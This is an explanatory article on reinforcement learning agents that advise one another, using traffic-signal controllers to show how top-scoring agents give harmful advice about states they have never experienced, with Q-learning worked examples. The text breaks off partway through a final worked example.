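# Harmful advice from learning agents with unrepresentative experience

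## Background: how agents learn from reward and advise one another

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. This takes many trials, but agents can reduce the number by sharing what they have learned, as Tan (1993) showed in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid. The agent that gives advice is the advisor and the agent that receives it is the advisee, though many papers say teacher and student. Designers usually choose the agent with the best results so far as the advisor, but those results may cover only some of the situations it gives advice about. In *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, Nunes and Oliveira (2002) used the term "ill advice" for the harmful advice that some high-scoring agents gave about very heavy traffic, which those agents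 had by luck never encountered.

### A controller at a crossing

Nunes and Oliveira's agents set traffic lights, and one of their crossings will serve as the running example. Cars arrive in four lanes, from the north, south, east and west. At the start of each green-yellow-red cycle, the agent decides only what share of the green time to give the north and south lanes, and the east and west lanes get the rest.

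The *state* is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice. Here it consists of four numbers, each lane's share of all the incoming cars, so (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) means seven cars in ten are coming from the north. The controller rounds these shares to tenths, which leaves 286 possible states. The *action* is the green share it picks, in steps of 0.05. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting, which measures how well things are going. At this crossing it is high when the cars in the incoming lanes have not been there long.

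A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over the long run, which may not be the one that earns the most now. An action with a poor immediate return may lead to states with much better returns (Castagna, 2025, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Conversely, a long green light for the north road may clear it but leave a queue on the east road that reduces reward for several cycles.

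### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn such a policy. The agent keeps a Q-table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and choosing well afterward. The crossing has 286 states and at most 21 green shares to choose from, so its Q-table needs up to 6,006 entries.

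After each cycle the agent knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it got and the new state s′. It then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

- **r** is the reward that has just arrived.
- **max Q(s′, b)** is the best value of the next state, meaning the highest entry in its row over all actions b. It stands in for all the reward still to come.
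- **γ**, the discount, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. Nunes and Oliveira tried values from 0.6 to 0.8.
- **α**, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Theirs started between 0.5 and 0.7 and shrank to 0.012 as training went on.

Suppose the entry for a green share of 0.65 in the northern-rush state is 0.50. The controller tries 0.65, gets a reward of 0.8 and lands in a state whose best entry is 2.0. With γ at 0.7, the new evidence comes to 0.8 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.2, which is 1.7 above the old entry. With α at 0.5, the entry moves half that distance, to 1.35.

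The update leaves the rest of the table unchanged, which matters more for the present subject. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) write the update with two branches, one for the state-action pair that the agent has just tried and an "otherwise" branch in which the value stays as it was. One cycle at the crossing therefore changes one number and leaves up to 6,005 others as they were. The entry for a pair that the agent has never tried still holds its initial value, which the programmer set, perhaps to zero, before the first car arrived and which does not represent knowledge.

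Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning works represents the agent's experience as a deck of cards, with one card for each step, the newest on top, and a bottom card that holds the initial values. To find the value of an action in a state, one searches down the deck for cards that record that action in that state. Each matching card is used with probability equal to the learning rate; otherwise the search continues. If the agent has tried the action there often, the search will almost certainly stop at a real experience, but if it has never tried the action there, no card matches and the search returns the initial value. With a constant learning rate of 0.5, the weight of the initial value falls from 100 percent before the first try to 50 percent after one try and about 3 percent after five.

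The proof that the table converges to the correct values also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong condition, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one. The theorem does not cover an agent that has never visited some states.

### Exploration, and why identical learners diverge

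If the controller always took the action with the highest entry, it would rarely learn whether another action was better. So it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing a different action. Exploration reduces reward in the short run, and Castagna describes finding the right amount of it as a major challenge of reinforcement learning.

Tan's agents and those of Nunes and Oliveira explored in the same way, by drawing actions at random with probabilities that depend on the table:

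p(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b, and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the draw is. If two actions have entries of 1.0 and 0.7, the agent picks the weaker one about 35 times in 100 at T = 0.5 and about once in 400 at T = 0.05. Nunes and Oliveira lowered the temperature during training, as is common, so an action with a low entry that the agent passed over early on will probably stay untried.

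Suppose two controllers start with the same program and the same table, at two crossings of the same design. At first all the entries in a row are equal, so each controller chooses at random. One tries a green share of 0.65 in some state and does well, while the other tries 0.30 there and does badly. Their tables now differ, so their next choices differ too, and those choices help determine which states come next. Tan notes that agents on the same task can hold different policies because they may have explored different parts of the state space.

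The other source of luck is the traffic. Cars arrive at random, so one crossing may get a rush from the north that the other never gets. Exploration helps little here, because the controller can try an unusual green share but cannot make more cars come from the north. Early success may even make the problem worse, since a controller that clears its lanes well from the start has fewer long queues to learn from.

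### What one agent can send another

Castagna groups what agents share in the literature into advised actions, feedback on the advisee's choices, Q-values and recorded experience, and adds that an agent may also take over a whole learned model. Tan's hunter agents could also share what they currently saw. Recommended actions, recorded episodes, and whole tables or sets of parameters matter most for unrepresentative experience, and they differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the sender's experience.

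A *recommended action* is the simplest form of advice. The advisee sends its current state, and the advisor replies with the action it would take, such as a green share of 0.65. In their survey *Agents Teaching Agents*, Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) identify this as the most common form of instruction between automated agents. It is common because the two agents only need to agree on what the states and actions mean, so an agent with a Q-table can advise one with a neural network. But the reply contains no information about the advisor's experience. An advisor with a Q-table looks up the row for the state and returns the action with the highest entry. It can do this even if the row holds only initial values, using a tie-break if necessary, so a reply of 0.65 looks the same whether it is based on a thousand cycles or none.

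In some designs, the advice includes a little more information. In *Do you want to play a game?* (2024), which describes agents that learn tic-tac-toe, the advisor sends back either a failure message or an action with a score. The failure message lets the advisor decline to give advice. The score is the action's value, scaled against the other values in the advisor's policy, and the paper treats it as a measure of confidence. But a value is an estimate of reward that one lucky try can raise, and it doesn't show how many tries it is based on.

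*Recorded episodes* show the receiver far more of the sender's experience. Tan defines an episode as a sequence of steps, each with what the agent sensed, what it did and what reward it got. When one of Tan's hunters caught its prey, it sent the whole episode to its partner, which replayed the steps to update its own table as if the experience were its own. A receiver can count how often a state occurs in such a record, and if the state never occurs, the receiver cannot learn anything false about it from the record. But Tan's hunters sent only the episodes that ended in a capture, and a receiver of such a selection sees only where the sender has succeeded, not everywhere it has been. Sending every episode would close that gap but require a great deal of communication. Nunes and Oliveira add that agents which share all their episodes amount to a single learner and may all follow the same path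 through the search space.

A *whole table* falls in between, since a receiver that knows the initial values can look for entries that still equal them and suspect that the sender never tried those actions. The receiver cannot tell whether an entry rests on two tries or two hundred, and untried actions become harder to identify once agents average their tables, as Tan's did in one experiment. With a neural network the receiver loses even this clue, because training on one state shifts weights that affect the output for many others. *Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Oliveira and Nunes, 2005) raises two further objections to sending complete parameter sets. The method excludes agents that cannot use each other's learning structures, and a solution that fits the sender's local conditions may be useless elsewhere and erase what the receiver had already learned.

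### Scores, visit counts and coverage

An advisee that gets only a recommended action usually has to judge it by the advisor's *performance score*, which is the advisor's average reward over a period. Nunes and Oliveira used a period of 50 light cycles, called an *epoch*, and each agent announced its best epoch average so far.

An average like this weights every state by how often the agent was in it. If N(s) is the number of cycles an agent spent in state s, N the total, and r̄(s) its mean reward there, then

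score = Σ N(s)/N · r̄(s)

and a state with N(s) = 0 drops out of the sum. The agent's policy for that state could be excellent or disastrous and the score would be the same to the last decimal.

The problem can be worse than that, because a difficult state lowers the score of any controller that meets it. Suppose controller A spends all 50 cycles of an epoch in balanced traffic and earns 0.9 in each. Controller B also earns 0.9 in each of 40 balanced cycles, but it faces a northern rush in the other ten and earns only 0.5 in each of those. A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.82. Anyone who picks the advisor by score will ask A about northern rushes, although only B has dealt with one.

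An agent's *visit count*, the number of times it has been in a state or has tried a given action there, would expose the mistake. *Coverage* describes which states and actions the agent's experience includes, and how often. A long run does not guarantee good coverage. Nunes and Oliveira's simulations usually lasted 1,600 epochs, or 80,000 decisions. That would come to about 13 tries for each of 6,006 entries if the decisions were spread evenly, but traffic does not spread them evenly.

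The most exact work on coverage comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot run new trials. An advisor is in much the same position while answering, since it cannot try things before it replies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that has to improve its treatments using existing medical records. If the records never include a state that the best policy would reach, they contain no information about what to do there. Theorists measure the mismatch between the data and the best policy with a *concentrability coefficient*, usually defined as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy would visit the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the best policy would spend 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 percent of the data, the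 coefficient is at least 10. If that pair is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, warns that algorithms can assign unrealistically high values to state-action pairs that the data barely contain, so a high estimate can hide poor coverage. The field's usual remedy, "pessimism", deliberately lowers the estimates for rarely visited pairs, which keeps the agent to states and actions that its data cover well.

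*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data for offline learning may not need to cover everything uniformly, because the aim is to find a single near-optimal policy, not to evaluate every possible one. An agent that acts only for itself can therefore ignore states that its own good policy never leads to, but an advisor may be asked about them. The questions come from whatever state the advisee is in, and an advisee that is doing badly is quite likely to be in one that a good agent seldom reaches.

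Da Silva and colleagues found that most of the literature assumes instructions are reliable, even though a well-meaning teacher may have a worse policy than the learner in some situations. Castagna observes that several newer methods estimate the advisee's uncertainty, which helps to decide when to ask, but do not assess the advisor's proficiency. Oliveira and Nunes separate two comparisons that an advisee might make before accepting advice, one of how well each agent performs and one of how much experience each has had with the situation at hand. They warn that the performance comparison is itself hard to interpret, because a traffic crossing may be empty at one time of day and past saturation at another, and a policy's average score depends on which of the two it faced. Comparing experience requires information that a score does not contain.

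## Traffic lights, 2002: experts that had never seen heavy traffic

Nunes and Oliveira tested whether agents that learn by different methods can help one another. They gave each of five agents its own crossing. Because no roads connected the crossings, traffic jams could not spread between them, and the agents could affect one another only through advice.

### The simulated traffic

The simulator counts time in turns. A green-yellow-red cycle takes 100 turns, so an epoch of 50 cycles takes 5,000. Cars move forward at a constant speed, stop at yellow and red lights and never crash. On each turn the simulator may add a car at the start of each lane, if there is room. The probability of a new car climbs steadily and then drops back to its minimum, like the teeth of a saw:

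p(t) = m + (M − m) · ((t + T₀) mod T) / T

Here m is the lowest probability, M is the highest, T is the length of one tooth in turns, and T₀ sets where on the tooth the lane starts. Nunes and Oliveira took m from 0.01 to 0.1, M from 0.01 to 0.3 and T from 50 to 5,000. With the widest range and the longest tooth, a lane gets about one new car per cycle at the bottom of the tooth and about 30 at the top. An incoming lane holds at most 60 cars, so near the top of the tooth, two cycles without a green light would fill it.

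In the most interesting trials, some lanes of a crossing had a steady medium flow while others had high peaks with almost no traffic in between. Usable settings were hard to find because slight changes produced traffic that no strategy could keep moving, or traffic so easy that the agents mastered it in a few learning steps.

Each crossing's reward depends on the average age of the cars in its incoming lanes, counted in turns since the simulator created them. Nunes and Oliveira first made the reward fall in a straight line as the age rose. This did not separate good conditions from bad ones clearly enough, so they replaced the line with a curve that drops steeply around a certain age.

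In some trials the state consisted only of the four traffic shares. These can be the same for 4 waiting cars as for 200, which is an example of state aliasing (different real conditions recorded as the same state). In other trials the state also included the age of the car nearest the light in each lane, which gives some sign of a jam. This increased the number of states in the Q-table from 286 to 1,225.

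### Four learners and a fixed rule

Three of the learners use a small neural network that takes in the state and outputs a green share. They differ in how they search for good weights, the numbers that determine the network's output.

The random-walk agent adds a random amount to each weight, runs the new weights for an epoch and keeps them only if the epoch's average reward beats its best so far. Simulated annealing works the same way but sometimes accepts a worse set of weights, with a probability that shrinks during training. This helps it leave a mediocre solution that no small change can improve. The evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 20 to 30 networks, tries each for one epoch, and builds the next population by copying, mixing and randomly changing the best. The fourth learner is the Q-learning agent, which uses a table.

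The fifth agent does not learn. When the state consists of shares, it compares the busier of the north and south lanes with the busier of the east and west lanes:

green share = max(N, S) / (max(N, S) + max(E, W))

With 30 cars in the north lane, 6 in the south, 10 in the east and 4 in the west, this agent gives north and south 30/40, or 0.75, of the green time. It served as a baseline and took no part in the advice.

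### How an agent asked for advice

For the first 2 to 10 epochs, the agents exchanged no advice. This kept them from trading random answers and gave each of them time to reach a credible score. After that they followed these steps:

1. At the start of each epoch, every agent broadcasts the best average reward it has reached in any epoch so far.
2. At the start of each light cycle, an agent computes its own average since the epoch began and finds the highest score that another agent has broadcast.
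3. If its own average is below a certain fraction of that score, usually 0.8, it sends its current state to the agent with that score.
4. The advisor switches back to the parameters it used in its best epoch, applies them to the state and returns a green share.
5. The advisee trains on this answer, then runs the state through its own updated parameters and sets its lights accordingly.

If the best broadcast score is 0.90, the threshold is 0.72. An agent asks for help if it has averaged 0.70 since the start of the epoch, but not if it has averaged 0.75.

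Under this rule, agents in heavy traffic tend to get advice from agents that have seen little of it. An agent's average is low mostly when its queues are long, so many of the requests come from heavy traffic, while the agent with the best score is likely to be one that has avoided it.

### Advice in the Q-table

The three network learners learn from advice by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to move its output towards a desired one, in this case the advised green share. A Q-table has no such output to correct, so Nunes and Oliveira adapted the Q-learning update. The agent finds the green share in its table closest to the advice and rewards that entry as if it had tried the action.

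Since it has not tried the action, it has no next state s′ to put into the formula. It uses an average over the states that this action has led to in the past:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b), where p(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, x)

Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s has led this agent to s′. The denominator sums over all the states x that have followed the action.

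Suppose the entry for a green share of 0.30 in some congested state is 0.50, and the agent has tried this share there four times. Three tries led to a state whose best entry is 2.0 and one to a state whose best entry is 1.2, so the average is 1.8. Nunes and Oliveira do not specify which number replaces the reward. If it is 1, the top of the scale, a discount of 0.7 gives 1 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 2.26. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry rises from 0.50 to 1.38, even though the agent has not tried the share again.

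An agent that encounters a traffic jam for the first time has even less information. All its counts for that state are zero, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The paper does not explain what the program did in this case. If the program treated the missing average as zero, the stand-in for the reward would still raise the entry.

The entry then does not distinguish advice from the agent's own experience. If the agent later becomes the top scorer, it may pass the advised action on to others as its own best choice.

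The advisee can in principle correct a mistake. The higher entry makes it more likely to try the action, and a poor result then lowers the entry again. But a poor result also keeps the agent's average below the threshold, so in the next cycle the agent asks the same advisor, which may raise the entry again. This loop would fit Nunes and Oliveira's observation that bad advice or blind reliance can hinder learning, "sometimes beyond recovery".

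### What happened in the trials

Nunes and Oliveira report on 30 full trials. Simulating the usual 1,600 epochs took four to five hours on a 1.5 GHz Pentium IV, and they had to run each scenario twice, with and without advice.

Advice often helped. In one trial, simulated annealing found a much better solution early on, and the random-walk and Q-learning agents followed within a few epochs, suddenly gaining more than 10 percent. Usually, the advised agents came close to the best agent's score within a few epochs and improved little after that. Advice also protected agents from badly chosen settings. Without it, some agents reduced their exploration too early, dropped to a poor score and stayed there for the rest of the trial. This rarely happened when agents exchanged advice.

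Advice sometimes raised the final score of the best agent, but less often than Nunes and Oliveira had expected. In some trials, the advised agents improved quickly and then slowed down, and the agents that learned alone gradually overtook them. Even a top-scoring agent did not necessarily control traffic well. Every learner beat the fixed rule in the trial that Nunes and Oliveira chose to illustrate the benefits of advice, but they note that this was not frequent.

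The paper calls ill advice one of the most interesting problems observed. Some agents were lucky in how they started and explored, so they never experienced very heavy traffic, and their best parameters did not suit it. When another agent asked them about heavy traffic, their advice was harmful as well as useless, because it was "stamped with the 'quality' of an expert".

This was easy to see in the Q-learning agent, which gave advice about states it had never visited, even far into the trials. A full run allows an average of about 280 visits to each state, or 65 in the larger version of the table, so lack of time does not explain the gap. The three network learners may have had similar gaps, but they had no table of states where an observer could find them.

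### Why the best epoch is often an easy one

The advisor's score is the highest of many noisy averages, so it is usually inflated by luck. Suppose an agent's epoch averages are normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, purely because of chance in the traffic. The best of 100 epochs will then be around 0.875, and the agent will broadcast that score until a later epoch beats it.

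Nunes and Oliveira knew that unequal epochs would distort the comparison, so they took care to make epochs equally hard, as measured by how often new cars appeared. The longest tooth they used was 5,000 turns, the length of an epoch, so every epoch contained at least one full tooth's worth of traffic in each lane. They avoided slower changes in traffic because a fair comparison would then have required much longer epochs.

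Epochs could still differ. If a tooth lasts 3,000 turns and the probability runs from 0.01 to 0.3, an epoch covers one and two-thirds teeth. The average probability of a new car then cycles through 0.136, 0.155 and 0.174 from epoch to epoch, so the busiest epoch gets over a quarter more cars than the quietest. Lanes with teeth of different lengths also peak together in some epochs and separately in others, which changes the difficulty even if the number of cars stays the same.

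Equal arrivals would not solve the problem, because the traffic at a crossing also depends on how the agent controls it. The same stream of cars can produce a jam under one controller and short queues under another. The reward measures how long the queued cars have been on the road, so an epoch with a high average reward is almost by definition one without a serious jam. Choosing the parameters from the best epoch therefore means choosing those used when there was the least congestion. These parameters may be very good at preventing jams, but the advisee needs advice on clearing a jam that has already formed.

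This selection affects the network learners more than the Q-learner. A network learner reverts to the weights of its best epoch and sets aside what it learned in later, harder epochs. The Q-learner answers from its current table, which includes everything it has learned so far, so its worst gaps are the states it has not visited during the run.

### What the trials leave open

Nunes and Oliveira do not report how often agents gave bad advice or how much it reduced reward. Their comparison of runs with and without advice measures only the combined effect of good and bad advice. To isolate the harm, they would have needed a third kind of run, in which the advisor gave no advice about states it had never visited.

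Most of the paper's results track the best quality an agent had reached so far, which also tends to hide the damage. An agent that causes a jam by following bad advice loses reward in that epoch, but its best score doesn't change. The harm shows up only as an improvement that comes late or not at all.

The 30 trials differed in car arrivals, lane sizes, car speeds and the settings of the learning algorithms, so they were not repetitions of one experiment. Nunes and Oliveira call the results preliminary and say they were still gathering the data for a sound statistical comparison.

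Nunes and Oliveira published a peer-reviewed journal version in 2003, but it adds no evidence on ill advice. They describe the same series of 30 trials, repeat the passage about lucky agents almost word for word and still call the results preliminary. They leave out the saw-tooth formula and the remark about equally hard epochs. The only finding they state more precisely is that advice sped up learning more often than it disturbed it at the start of training.

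The experiment therefore shows that harmful advice can arise in a simple system, but not how serious the problem was. The visits missing from the Q-table are direct evidence of the gap in experience.

### Later tests on unseen demand

More recent work measures how badly a successful controller can do in traffic heavier than any it trained on. *SelectLight* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 28 crossings modelled on a district of Lianyungang in China, with a baseline of 6,350 vehicles an hour and heavier demand of 1.5 and 2 times that number. One of the controllers tested, IPPO, is a neural network that decides every five seconds whether to keep the current green phase or move to the next. The study compared it with actuated control, a fixed rule that extends or ends a green light according to readings from road detectors.

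The table gives the average queueing at a crossing over one simulated hour, in vehicle-seconds, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Controller | Baseline demand | 1.5 times baseline | 2 times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated control | 12,533 | 21,644 | 38,586 |
| IPPO, trained at baseline | 11,683 | 20,207 | 55,344 |
| IPPO, trained at 1.5 times baseline | 11,925 | 19,466 | 35,052 |
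| IPPO, trained at 2 times baseline | 12,893 | 20,959 | 33,118 |

The network trained at baseline demand has the best score of the four controllers at that demand. At twice that demand it has by far the worst, with 43 percent more queueing than the actuated rule and 67 percent more than the network trained on the heavy traffic. An advisee that chose its advisor by the baseline score would therefore pick the worst of the four for heavy traffic.

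Lack of experience does much less harm in the middle column. At 1.5 times the baseline, the same network has only about 4 percent more queueing than the one that trained at that level, and it still beats the actuated rule. Limited capacity is one likely reason for the jump in harm at the highest level. The busiest crossing uses about 63 percent of its capacity at baseline. If use grows in proportion to demand, it reaches 95 percent at the middle level and 127 percent at the highest, where queues can no longer clear.

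The damage also depends on the design. A version of the network that exchanges information with neighbouring crossings had 26 percent more queueing than its counterpart trained on the doubled demand. The loss was under 10 percent for SelectLight, the team's own system. Its network only chooses among signal plans that a traffic model computes for the current conditions, so its behaviour depends less on the conditions it was trained on.

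The eight simulated runs vary the test traffic but not the training. No controller advised another, so the figures measure only how well a policy performs outside its experience. The harm to an advisee would depend on how often it asked for advice and how closely it followed the answers.

A score can also fail to show that a controller's experience was narrow when the directions of traffic change but the amount stays similar. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on a single traffic pattern at a four-way crossing and another on three patterns, including the first. On the pattern used to train both, the narrowly trained controller did slightly better overall. It cut delay more than the other controller on four of the eight movements through the crossing, and by the same amount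 on two. On a very different pattern that neither was trained on, it did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the broadly trained controller beat actuated control on most movements.

Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, looked for a way to predict such failures from the traffic alone. They created 20 scenarios with 4,000 vehicles each, trained or calibrated a controller on each scenario and tested every controller on all 20. To compare two scenarios, they divided the hour into five-minute intervals and counted, for each movement, the intervals in which the numbers of vehicles differed substantially. Travel times tended to grow with this distance between the training and test scenarios, and the link was stronger for the learned controller than for an actuated one. The measure needs only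 traffic counts, so an advisee could in principle compare its own traffic with the advisor's training traffic before accepting advice. But some scenarios fitted the trend poorly, so a small distance would not guarantee good advice.

### The remedies of 2002

Nunes and Oliveira suggested several ways to deal with bad advice. An advisee could combine answers from several advisors, which would help if at least some of them had experienced heavy traffic. An agent that had been through an extreme situation could also send a record of it to the others without being asked. This would address the cause most directly, since it would give examples of heavy traffic to agents that had never experienced it.

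They placed more hope in trust. An advisee would learn from experience which advisors to believe. Ideally, it would judge each advisor separately for each situation, so that it could treat the same agent as an expert on light traffic and a novice in a jam. But this trust takes time to build, and the advisee may have to follow some bad advice about jams before it learns whom to distrust. Oliveira and Nunes later continued this work on whom to ask and when, using a traffic simulation and a pursuit game.

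The other main proposal was for advisors to measure the quality of their own advice. The Q-learning agent already had much of what it needed. It counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and adding up the counts for one state and action gives the number of times it had tried that action there. It used these counts to absorb advice, but the protocol did not have it check them before giving advice.

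## A worked example: what a Q-table says about a state it has never visited

Nunes and Oliveira published neither their Q-learning agent's table nor its starting values, so a reader cannot trace a piece of ill advice from the table to the reward it cost. A constructed example makes this possible. It has two agents, two traffic conditions, two actions and invented numbers. The discount is zero, so an entry in the Q-table estimates only the next reward. The rewards are fixed:

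| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Action 1 could be a plan with short green phases and action 2 a plan with long ones. Short phases keep waits down when there are few cars, while long phases waste less time on yellow lights when queues are long.

Agent A has encountered only light traffic. It tried both actions there, came to prefer action 1, and broadcasts a score of 0.9. Agent B encounters both kinds of traffic and always takes action 2.

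### From an empty row to a lost reward

This is A's table, with the number of times A has tried each action:

| State | Entry for action 1 | Tries | Entry for action 2 | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.9 | 900 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Heavy traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heavy-traffic row still holds the zeros it had before training began. When B asks about heavy traffic, A's program looks for the highest entry in that row and finds a tie. Many programs then take whichever action comes first. For example, NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function that finds the position of a maximum and, according to its documentation, returns the first one in a tie. A program that uses this function will answer "action 1", which is the worse choice by 0.5.

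Let h be the share of B's cycles in which traffic is heavy. With its own policy, B earns on average

0.8(1 − h) + 0.6h = 0.8 − 0.2h

Under the asking rule of 2002, B asks for advice when its average is below 0.8 times A's score, which is 0.72. This happens when h is above 0.4. If B then does whatever A recommends, it earns

0.9(1 − h) + 0.1h = 0.9 − 0.8h

A's advice about light traffic is good and gains B 0.1 per cycle, but B loses 0.5 in each heavy cycle. The advice therefore helps B overall only if there are more than five light cycles for every heavy one, or h is below 1/6. If B uses its long-run average to decide whether to ask, it asks only when h is above 0.4, where the advice always harms it. At h = 0.5, the advice lowers B's average from 0.70 to 0.50.

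The fall also keeps B asking for advice. An advised heavy cycle earns 0.62 less than the threshold and an advised light cycle earns only 0.18 more, so B needs more than three light cycles to make up for each heavy one. Once B follows A, its average stays below the threshold unless h drops below 0.225. At h = 0.3, B would earn 0.74 by itself, which is above the threshold, so it would not ask. If it is already following A, it earns 0.66 and keeps asking.

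In Nunes and Oliveira's protocol, the average resets at the start of each epoch, which makes it easier to fall into this loop. Suppose the first cycle of an epoch is heavy. B earns 0.6, which is below the 0.72 threshold, so it asks A in the second cycle. If that cycle is also heavy, B earns 0.1 and its average drops to 0.35. B then needs five light cycles in a row to bring its average back above the threshold.

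B follows the advice exactly, so these losses are probably larger than a real advisee's would be. A real advisee could learn from a reward of 0.1 to stop taking action 1.

### Other ways to break the tie

A's program could also choose at random between equal entries. B would then average 0.35 in heavy traffic, halfway between 0.1 and 0.6, and 0.9 − 0.55h overall. The advice would beat B's own policy only when h is below 2/7 (about 0.29). That threshold is below 0.4, so B still asks only when the advice harms it.

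| Share of heavy cycles | B's own policy | Does B ask? | Following A, tie goes to action 1 | Following A, tie broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | No | 0.82 | 0.845 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | No | 0.66 | 0.735 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.46 |

A random choice is more likely to be wrong when there are more actions to choose from. In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) calculate the error rate for an agent on a grid of nine squares with four possible moves, only one of which is best. They fill in the agent's table from one successful demonstration that passes through five squares and leave the other four at zero. In the five demonstrated squares, the agent picks a wrong move 7.5 percent of the time because it explores a little. In the four blank squares, it picks at random and is wrong 75 percent of the time. The average over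 all nine squares is 37.5 percent, half the rate with no demonstration.

Basiri Azad and Boedecker treat this average as an upper bound, because an agent with a partly filled table tends to stay near the squares it has information about. But an advisee that asks for advice only when it is on one of the four blank squares gets a wrong move 75 percent of the time, the same rate as if there had been no demonstration.

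Suppose, finally, that the program takes the last of several equal entries. A then correctly recommends action 2 in heavy traffic. B earns 0.9 − 0.3h by following A, which is more than it earns with its own policy at any mix of light and heavy traffic. Which of the equal entries a program takes can depend on the software version. In a forum thread titled *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of the machine-learning library PyTorch got the last position from a row of four zeros in version 1.6.0, and another user recalled that later versions had fixed this. Changing to a later version would therefore make A's advice about heavy traffic wrong, even with the same table and experience.

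The asking rule increases the difference between good and bad guesses. At h = 0.5, the correct guess raises B's average to 0.75, above the threshold, so B stops asking and returns to its own policy until its average falls again. The wrong guess lowers the average, so B asks in every cycle.

Tie-breaking can also affect what agents learn. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares learners on a task with two equally good policies. Those that broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered action clearly preferred one policy, and those that favoured the higher-numbered action preferred the other. Either choice was fine there because the tied actions were equally good, but the entries in A's heavy-traffic row are equal only because A has no information about either action.

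### How the starting value shapes the advice

If A has never been in heavy traffic, every uniform starting value leads to a tie. The starting value matters once A has tried one of the two actions there. Suppose A meets heavy traffic only once and tries one action. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for that action moves halfway from its starting value to the reward. The table below gives the resulting row and A's advice for three set-ups. In one, every reward is lower by 1, as it might be if the designer added a penalty for delay. This makes all the rewards negative without changing which action is better.

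| Set-up | A tried only action 1 (the bad one) | A tried only action 2 (the good one) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0, positive rewards | (0.05, 0): advises action 1 | (0, 0.30): advises action 2 |
| Start at 0, negative rewards | (−0.45, 0): advises action 2 | (0, −0.20): advises action 1 |
| Start at 1, positive rewards | (0.55, 1): advises action 2 | (1, 0.80): advises action 1 |

When the table starts at zero and rewards are positive, A recommends whatever it has tried, however bad the result was. In the other two set-ups, it recommends whatever it has not tried, even if the action it tried had a good result. In every case, A compares one real experience with a number the programmer chose.

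Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, call a start at zero "pessimistic" when no reward is negative, because zero is then the lowest value an entry can have. They illustrate its effect with a single state in which one action gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry chooses at random the first time, because both entries are zero. The entry for the chosen action then rises above zero, so the agent repeats that action forever, with an even chance that it is the one with the smaller reward.

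Nunes and Oliveira's Q-learning agent chose actions at random, with probabilities based on their entries, so it was not stuck in this way while learning. With a row of (0.05, 0) and a temperature of 0.5, it would take action 1 only 52.5 percent of the time. But when it gave advice, it returned the action with the highest entry, so the difference of 0.05 would make it recommend action 1 to every advisee in that state.

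An "optimistic" start sets every entry at or above the highest reward the agent could earn. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry then tries action 1, gets less reward than the entry predicted, and tries action 2 on its next visit. After two visits the row is (0.55, 0.80) and A's advice is right. Designers like optimistic starts for this reason, but the correction requires two visits to heavy traffic, and A has by chance never encountered it.

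Until then, optimism makes the missing experience harder to notice. A's heavy-traffic row is (1, 1), while its light-traffic row, based on a thousand cycles, peaks at 0.9. If A sent the entry with its advice as a sign of confidence, it would appear most confident about the state it has never seen. In *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, Poole and Mackworth warn that an agent with optimistic starting values can "hallucinate" for a long time that some actions are good, with no real evidence. For fast learning, they advise starting as close as possible to the final values.

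Optimistic initial values are still common. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies an algorithm that started its values at twice the number of steps left in the task, which is more reward than the agent could receive. Halving them greatly affected learning.

### How an untested state distorts the value of a visited one

With a discount of zero, the gap in A's experience affects only the heavy-traffic row. A positive discount spreads the effect to other rows, because each update then includes the best entry in the next state's row.

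Suppose a run lasts two cycles, the discount is 0.5 and the table has separate rows for each cycle. Traffic is light in the first cycle. In the second, it is heavy if the agent took action 1 and light if it took action 2. Whenever traffic turns heavy, a human operator takes over the lights and the agent's record of that run ends. The agent therefore sees heavy traffic arrive many times but never acts in it.

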